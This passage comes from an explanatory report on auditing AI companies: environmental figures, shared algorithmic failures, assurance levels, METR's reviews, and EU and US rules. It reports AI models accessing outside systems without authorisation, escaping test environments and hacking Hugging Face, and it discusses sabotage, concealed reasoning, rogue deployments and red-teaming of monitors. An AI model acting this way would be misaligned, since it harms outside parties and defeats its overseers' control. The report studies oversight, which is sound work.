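|---|---|---|
| What it measured | The median text prompt in the Gemini apps | An answer of 400 tokens, about a page, from its assistant Le Chat |
| Energy | 0.24 watt-hours | Not given |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent | 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| What the figure left out | Training, outside networks, users' devices, and water used to generate electricity | Users' devices; training appears only in a separate total |
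| Who did and checked the work | Google's own employees | Mistral with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, a French state agency; two other consultancies reviewed it |

Mistral's greenhouse gas figure for Le Chat is 38 times as high as Google's for Gemini, and its water figure is about 170 times as high. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies calculated them differently. Google's are for a median prompt, which may get a much shorter answer than the one-page answer Mistral measured. Google also counts its clean energy purchases, which lowers its carbon figure. Mistral used a life-cycle analysis, which normally includes effects further up the supply chain, such as the water that power stations use.

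Even a single company's figure depends on what it counts. Google's 0.24 watt-hours includes the AI chips, the computers that support them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

Mistral also gave a total for its model Mistral Large 2. Training it and running it for 18 months produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and used 281,000 cubic metres of water. A total is more useful than a figure per prompt for judging the overall damage. Google did not say how many prompts Gemini receives, so outsiders can't multiply its per-prompt figure to get a total. A town that shares a reservoir with a data centre would instead need to know how much water that site takes and in which months.

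Google's paper is better described as a company disclosure than an audit, because nobody independent of Google took the measurements. Mistral's analysis is closer to an audit because outside reviewers checked the calculation, but they did not judge whether using 281,000 cubic metres of water was acceptable.

### Counting the people every system fails

If one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every other employer's software rejects them too. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) discusses this danger in markets where all employers or lenders use the same algorithm.

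Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the problem "outcome homogenization" and propose a way to measure it. They say that a person experiences a systemic failure if every decision-maker fails them. An auditor divides the share of people in that position by the share expected if the systems failed independently of one another:

**Ratio = observed share failed by every system ÷ the systems' failure rates multiplied together**

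Suppose 1,000 suitable people apply for jobs at three companies, and each company's hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 of them:

- Failure rate of each tool: 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20
- Expected share rejected by all three: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 8 people
- Observed share rejected by all three: 0.08, or 80 people
- Ratio: 0.08 ÷ 0.008 = 10

If all three tools rejected the same 200 people, the ratio would be 25, the highest possible in this example. If nobody was rejected by all three, it would be 0. In both cases, an audit of any one tool would find the same 20% error rate. Auditing all three would reveal the difference only if someone compared the names of the people each tool rejected.

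*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern in commercial AI services. It used records of how services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon had classified the same text, images and speech each year from 2020 to 2022. The records covered 11 datasets, with three services tested on each. In all 11, the three services failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The table applies the ratio to the error rates the paper reports for four of the datasets.

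| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | Expected share failed by all | Observed share failed by all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (facial expressions) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| WAIMAI (positive or negative reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | About 260 |

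The ratio is easy to misread on its own. FLUENT has by far the highest ratio, but all three services failed together on only 1% of its recordings, compared with 15.2% of the images in RAFDB. When systems are accurate, the expected share is so small that even a few shared failures produce a very large ratio. An auditor should therefore publish the observed share alongside the ratio.

Updates that a developer's own audit would have recorded as progress did little for the cases that all the services got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service came to classify a net 303 more WAIMAI reviews correctly. It corrected 78 reviews that the other two services had also misclassified, but it newly misclassified another 78 that they were getting wrong, so the number of shared failures did not fall. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, an average of 10% were in cases that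 both other services had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those where the improving service had room to improve.

Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two dermatologists, using 656 images of skin lesions. The models' shared failures were 8.2 percentage points above the expected level for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. But overall, the dermatologists failed together more than the models did, so replacing software with people would not necessarily eliminate shared failures.

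These results come from test files rather than actual decisions about jobs or diagnoses. They make it plausible that real hiring tools reject the same people, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Does a high ratio mean the systems are too alike?

Differences in how hard the cases are can produce a high ratio on their own. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 applicants have unusual CVs. Each tool wrongly rejects 150 of those 250 and 50 of the other 750, so its error rate is still 20%. Even if the tools fail independently within each group, all three will wrongly reject about 54 people instead of 8. The ratio is nearly 7, although the tools may have been built in different ways.

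Toups and colleagues found that difficulty explains part of the pattern. In one set of faces, the services were more likely to fail together on images that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some images that nearly everyone found easy. On the skin lesions, the models failed together about as often as chance would predict when both dermatologists were right, and more often when both were wrong. Toups and colleagues also point out that being left without a job is just as bad for an applicant whose CV was hard to classify, and that a case may be hard for the models only because their training data had similar gaps.

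Shared components are the other likely cause. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by training models for several tasks, either on data about the same people or on data about different people from the same source. Models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often, although their error rates were almost identical to the other models'. In census data, the effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. A bias audit that compares groups, like the one New York City requires, could therefore miss the effect.

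The results for shared models were mixed. Image models trained from scratch shared more failures than those adapted from the same large model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. For text models, how many failures they shared depended on the method of adaptation. So an auditor who learns that three employers use the same language model has good reason to investigate, but still has to measure the outcomes.

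Measuring them requires only black-box access to each system. Linking one person's results across several companies is harder, and privacy rules may prevent it. Bommasani and colleagues offer a group-level version of the ratio that doesn't require this linking, but it hides what happens to individuals. Hiring adds another difficulty because there is often no agreement on who deserved an interview. An auditor can count all rejections instead of only wrongful ones, but when there are more applicants than jobs, some people will get no offers however good the software is.

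### Who has to answer for the findings?

Critics can fairly object that ecosystem audits are vague, lack an agreed standard, and often leave it unclear who should act on them. How serious these objections are depends on the kind of ecosystem audit.

Birhane and colleagues describe the methods as "diffuse" and less precise than those of narrower audits. That description fits community workshops best. Stapleton and colleagues sorted ten and a half hours of recordings into more than 1,000 codes before identifying themes, and another team might have chosen different ones. But a workshop can produce a precise finding, such as the reaction to the 1 in 5 figure, and an agency could act on it by changing what its staff say to mothers. The description hardly applies to Thiel's count of images or to the ratio for shared failures, which are at least as exact as most model evaluations.

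The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for environmental audits. Google's and Mistral's figures could not be compared because the companies counted different things, and nobody has settled how much water an assistant may use. Regulators could make the figures comparable by requiring a common method, but how much water use is acceptable is a political question that an auditor can't answer alone. Data and labour audits can often use the law as a standard, since abuse images are illegal and many countries have laws on pay and safety at work. For shared failures, there is a formula but no threshold for passing. A ratio of 1 is only a baseline for comparison, and it would be unreasonable to require it where some cases really are harder.

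Workshops don't set a passing score for trust either, and probably shouldn't. An agency could use a reassuring leaflet to make participants more comfortable while treating families just as badly. It makes more sense to hold the agency to specific commitments, such as explaining a decision in terms that families understand.

The objection about responsibility is weakest where one organisation made the relevant choice. For example, a child welfare agency decides whether to use a risk model and what to tell families about it, and LAION could withdraw its dataset. Responsibility is harder to assign when contractors are involved, because OpenAI could point to Sama as the employer and Sama could point to the price in the contract. An auditor who has seen the contract can still say what each company controlled.

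The objection is largely correct for shared failures. Toups and colleagues acknowledge that a single company usually can't see the others' decisions, has no responsibility for the combined result and has little incentive to act alone. In some cases there would be an obvious company to audit, such as a vendor that had sold all three employers their hiring tool. Otherwise the finding concerns a whole market, and only a public body is likely to have both the authority to collect the data and a reason to want it.

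Toups and colleagues therefore want policymakers to monitor outcomes across companies and to provide a means of redress for people whom every system fails. Until someone is responsible for this, an auditor could prove that 80 suitable applicants had no chance at any of the three companies, and each company could truthfully reply that its own tool was no worse than its competitors'.

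## Should an audit cover the whole company?

No single company is accountable when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. But other harms result from one company's decisions, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine that company as a whole. Their January 2026 proposal applies to developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. An auditor who concentrates on one part of the company should explain how the findings bear on the rest, to avoid the errors that come from considering a part in isolation.

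### The harms an auditor would look for

The proposal covers risks that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. It has four categories:

- Misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and sexual images of children.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes critical files or resists human control.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data, or sabotage of the model itself.
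- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and also compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The comparison matters because a company could easily pass a check of its claims if they were almost empty, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". A company's own policies aren't a sufficient standard either, because Brundage and colleagues read developers' policies as covering information security fully but the other three categories only in part.

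Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The categories covered everything except two kinds of incident. Some did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are very capable but only at driving. Others did not cause very significant harm, such as the publication of a machine learning book with invented citations.

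This is good evidence that the list covers the kinds of harm that get reported. But both exceptions follow from limits the proposal had already set, and harms such as a class of pupils slowly getting worse at algebra go unreported.

### Models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine three "lenses". The first covers models and systems, including filters, system prompts and security safeguards. It also covers models the company uses only internally and versions for particular customers.

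The second is computing hardware. An auditor would ask how much computing power the company has, how well it protects that hardware and what it uses it for. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if the company cannot account for some of its use, it may have a project the auditor does not know about. Or it may keep poor records, which would suggest that it does not fully understand what it is doing.

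In a company-wide audit, the auditor would also examine governance: who decides whether to release a model, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners. This would help the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a reassuring safety report deserves more scrutiny if its author was under pressure to meet a launch date.

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the case for looking inside the company. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models under evaluation accessed outsiders' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

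These incidents, like AISI's in August, happened during tests, so a product audit would have come too late. A model evaluation would not have been enough either, because the danger depended partly on how the organisation ran its tests. An auditor would have needed to examine the testing arrangements beforehand.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a company can't be as sure of the findings as one who spends three years there. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how confident they can be in an audit's conclusion. In the table, a "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

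| Level and duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an API, with chain of thought and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, some red teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
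| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red teaming; interviews across the company; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
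| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or several parties working together |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams; inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident logs; physical tests of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

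An AAL-1 audit reveals little about a company as a whole, unless the company does almost nothing apart from the audited system. The auditor also takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. Audits start to cover the whole company at AAL-2, where an auditor might, for example, confirm that the company followed its own release procedure.

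Even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying. This is a serious limitation, though financial auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An audit at either higher level could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

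Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist workforce is a few hundred full-time employees, many of them in government institutes. Broad access also makes the auditor a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. These are good reasons to reserve the deepest audits for the companies whose failures would do the most damage.

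### Broad inside the company, narrow towards society

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers developers, but not companies that only deploy other developers' models, because developers control a model's basic abilities and behaviour. A company also counts as a developer if it trains a frontier model much further or adds significant features such as tool use.

The company behind the homework app would probably fall outside this definition, so an auditor would not examine its late-night notifications or unread reports of distress. If the model's developer sold the same app itself, the audit could cover both faults, even though the danger to pupils would be the same.

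Most of the framework also does not apply to open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues designed it largely to give auditors access to what companies keep private, but anyone can already download an open-weight model. The safeguards differ too, because a developer can't switch on a filter for people who run the model on their own computers. These are sensible reasons for a separate framework, but if the homework app switched to an open-weight model, even an audit of the model's developer would need different rules.

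The third exclusion is "structural" risk, which arises when AI changes the society around it. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of people losing skills as they rely on AI, the economy changing, and society coping less well with power cuts because it uses AI everywhere. They leave these out to concentrate on harm that an auditor can link to a particular company. It would be unfair to fail one developer for a change that many companies caused together.

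The line is hard to draw in practice, though. The proposal includes a pupil's emotional dependence on a chatbot, which it classes as an emergent social phenomenon. But if the pupil forgets how to write an essay because the chatbot writes them all, the proposal classes this as a loss of skill and leaves it out. A researcher could link that harm to a specific product too, by comparing pupils who use it with similar pupils who don't.

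The four categories also don't mention data labellers' pay or water use. An auditor could account for all of a developer's computing power, to make sure it was not training a model in secret, without checking how much water cools the chips. So the audit can be very broad inside the company and still leave out many of the people and resources the company affects. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose audits of structural risks, and they say someone could accept the rest of their proposal but prefer a different scope.

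### Could a company's own auditors do the work?

Many large companies have an internal audit department that checks other departments' work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* applies this idea to AI developers. It rates audits of three layers (the model, the controls around it and governance) by how quickly the findings go out of date, how much the audit costs and how much it disrupts model releases.

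| What the internal auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | Low | High | Medium |

Model audits are expensive because they need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date as people discover new jailbreaks. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three. System audits can use the skills of ordinary IT and security auditors. Governance changes slowly, and auditors already know how to examine it.

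These ratings are judgements, and the paper gives no prices. The ratings still suggest that a company seeking the most lasting assurance for the least money would have an incentive to choose a governance audit, even though it reveals the least about what the company's models can do. According to the paper, only model audits examine dangerous capabilities directly, and many developers already pay for outside model evaluations, which reduces the extra cost of including them.

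The paper favours a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside. Insiders can see sensitive information with less risk of a leak, but they may find it harder to criticise their employer. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing as a warning. The US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees doing this work perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

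An internal auditor who reports to the board has more protection than those employees did, but still works for the company, so internal audit makes more sense as an addition to outside audits than as a replacement. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for its signatories to have both. The paper also focuses on catastrophic risks, so even an internal audit of all three layers might not cover emotional dependence.

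### What outside reviewers have examined so far

The reviews to date go beyond testing a model, but each covers only part of a company. One of the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), examined the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model weakening safety research or putting hidden flaws in code.

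METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR spent about ten weeks on the work and saw the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and other private material. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability.

Anthropic first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model trained to avoid suspicious reasoning could learn to conceal it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who had tested only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering this.

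METR had less success checking Anthropic's answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but managed only one before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had used for newer models. Anthropic could review the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes.

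Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so they are partly assessing their own organisation's work, but the description seems fair. The review covered one kind of risk and relied heavily on what Anthropic said.

Later reviews of Anthropic's reports were more critical. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a section on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model.

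METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence, including METR's own evaluations, had appeared since the model's release. A simple pass would have hidden that Anthropic had reached a plausible conclusion with a weak argument.

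METR has also tested companies' controls directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Unlike a review of documents, these exercises can show whether a control works.

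METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a company-level audit of several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full chain of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

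The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until they approved the use of their private information, they could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. Participants could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer looking for a safer developer would have wanted them.

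Investigations after an incident can be even more demanding. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used AI to help read about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on that AI use alone, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR also had to worry about whether the AI was reliable.

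### Has anyone reached the second level?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in protecting confidential information and agreeing on methods. No auditor appears to have announced an AAL-2 audit by early December.

METR's report on four companies met some of the requirements for AAL-2. It covered the companies' internal models and practices, and METR had much more than public access. But the assessment window was one month, and the report dealt with only one of the many risks in the proposal. An AAL-2 auditor would also interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests and inspect records of its computing use. Companies also had the right to leave silently, which fits badly with the stronger independence that Brundage and colleagues want at this level.

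An arrangement at Anthropic may come closer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information. By early December the team had been there for about seven weeks, while AAL-2 requires months of work.

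Critics doubt that auditors inside a company will stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays may come to see employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because getting a million documents is as useless to them as getting none. METR's single interview in 2025 supports his point about access to people. An auditing organization could reduce the conflict between access and independence by rotating the staff it places in the company, or by having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

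Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, this arrangement could not qualify as an AAL-3 audit, however much access Accenture had, because AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

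## What do laws and voluntary commitments require auditors to cover?

METR could examine four AI developers because the companies gave it access. A law can require a company to admit an auditor, but it also sets what the auditor must examine. Europe's broadest audit law was written for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, while the newer American rules focus on developers of the most capable models.

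### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Article 37 requires the companies that run them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act and kept to any codes of conduct it has joined. These duties range from specific ones, such as offering users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, to the broad duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the company's service. Those risks include harm to elections, children's rights and users' mental well-being. An auditor therefore has to consider how a product affects people and society, though mostly by examining how the company assessed those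 effects.

Companies choose their own auditors, within limits. An auditing firm can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must give it access to data and premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them.

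Companies published the first reports, most of them written by large accountancy firms, in late November 2024. The reports give a separate conclusion on each duty in the Act. Where the Act uses a vague term, the auditors often judged the company by the company's own definition. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, the duties readers would most want to know about. Readers can learn from these reports whether a platform has a process for assessing risks to children, but not how many children the platform has harmed.

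The Commission had not designated any stand-alone chatbot by the end of 2025, even though OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone, well over twice the threshold for designation. After designation, a company has four months before the extra duties apply, and then up to a year to complete its first audit. If the Commission had designated ChatGPT on 1 January 2026, OpenAI would have had until about May 2027 to finish that audit.

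A chatbot can come under the Act sooner if it is part of a platform that is already on the list. X is on the list, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service, so X's auditor has good reason to ask about Grok. The homework app, which has few users and is made by a small company, would stay far below the threshold.

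### Two kinds of check under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.

A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets into a school. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring and education, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body gets involved mainly when the provider of a biometric system has not fully applied the official standards, or when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices.

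This self-assessment is broader than a model evaluation, because the provider has to consider the whole system, its intended purpose and the people who will oversee it. But self-assessment is a weak form of audit, and it may not count as one by Birhane and colleagues' definition, since the Act doesn't require the assessors to work separately from the builders. Most of the assessment also happens before the sale. The provider has to keep monitoring the system and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but no outsider has to visit a school to see how teachers use it.

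The homework app would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The education category covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned, place them at a level or watch for cheating in exams. An app that pupils use at home for help and company does not obviously do any of these. The Act would still require the app's makers to make sure pupils know they are talking to a machine.

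The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Fines are possible from 2 August 2026.

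Developers can show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
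- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code also commits them to have independent outside evaluators test the model for these risks. A developer can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception is understandable, given how few specialists there are, but it means that a shortage of evaluators can excuse a developer from outside testing.

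Under the Act, a hiring tool gets a fairly broad assessment, usually by its own maker, while a frontier model gets outside testers who look mainly at the model. Neither half of the Act requires an independent auditor to study a general-purpose chatbot in the form its users encounter.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino describes the four layers of checks that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

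1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

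The outside auditor therefore examines the company's controls. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The list is open-ended, so a developer could decide that flattery or emotional dependence is an alignment problem and put controls around it, but nothing requires it to do so.

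Controls are a sensible target, given what had just gone wrong at OpenAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster model testing, and the tests then went ahead without suitable security checks. An auditor who could talk to the worried staff might have uncovered this.

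In December the six companies agreed on dates. Stan reports that, besides hiring an outside auditor by 31 December, each company will form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI.)

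Under these dates, an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. This might help, because the auditor can point out standards that are too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge the results of their own advice.

The accord also leaves most of the audit's scope open. It lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", so a firm that only reran a set of cyber tests might satisfy it. It doesn't set an assurance level either. The fourth layer sends the auditor's findings to a committee of the company's board, so the public sees only what the company or the auditor agrees to release.

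Signing is voluntary, and Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six signatories, although Microsoft's chief executive had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Companies might still be reluctant to miss a date that the White House has published. The signatories left open whether the measures could later become law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the agreement was only a start.

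### What critics want added

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for a much wider scope than the accord later set. Evaluators would assess the company's systems, any significant incidents of real-world harm, and its practices in training, deployment and oversight. Including incidents matters most for products, because an auditor could then examine a case of self-harm after a long conversation with a chatbot, even if every control had worked as designed.

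The letter also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings and the kind of access they had. They should take no payment that depends on the result and have no other significant business with the company. Companies should use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

The condition about other business is the hardest for big consultancies to meet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large firms. An evaluator in that position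 may do careful technical work, but a finding that scared off Claude's customers would also hurt Accenture.

There are fewer such doubts about Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is working with METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and it states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, still questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic itself acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

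Some critics think audits are the wrong place to start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers. An auditor can report that a company rushed its safety tests, but if competitors are rushing too, the report alone may give the company little reason to slow down. Still, liability and audits can support each other, since an auditor's earlier warning would be very useful to a court deciding whether a developer was careless.

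Audit firms have made a narrower complaint. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An audit firm might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and reports that state what the assessor left out.

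Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Another industry commentary, the Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), states this interest openly, arguing that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by careless ones.

The firms' view of the problem is hard to dismiss, however, because people with quite different interests share it. The open letter asks for many of the same safeguards, and Anthropic, which buys such services, admits that standards are missing. The firms' proposed solution deserves more suspicion, because rules based on the practices of financial and cybersecurity auditing could shut out non-profits and academics who understand the models better. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some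 of the other's skills, and warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

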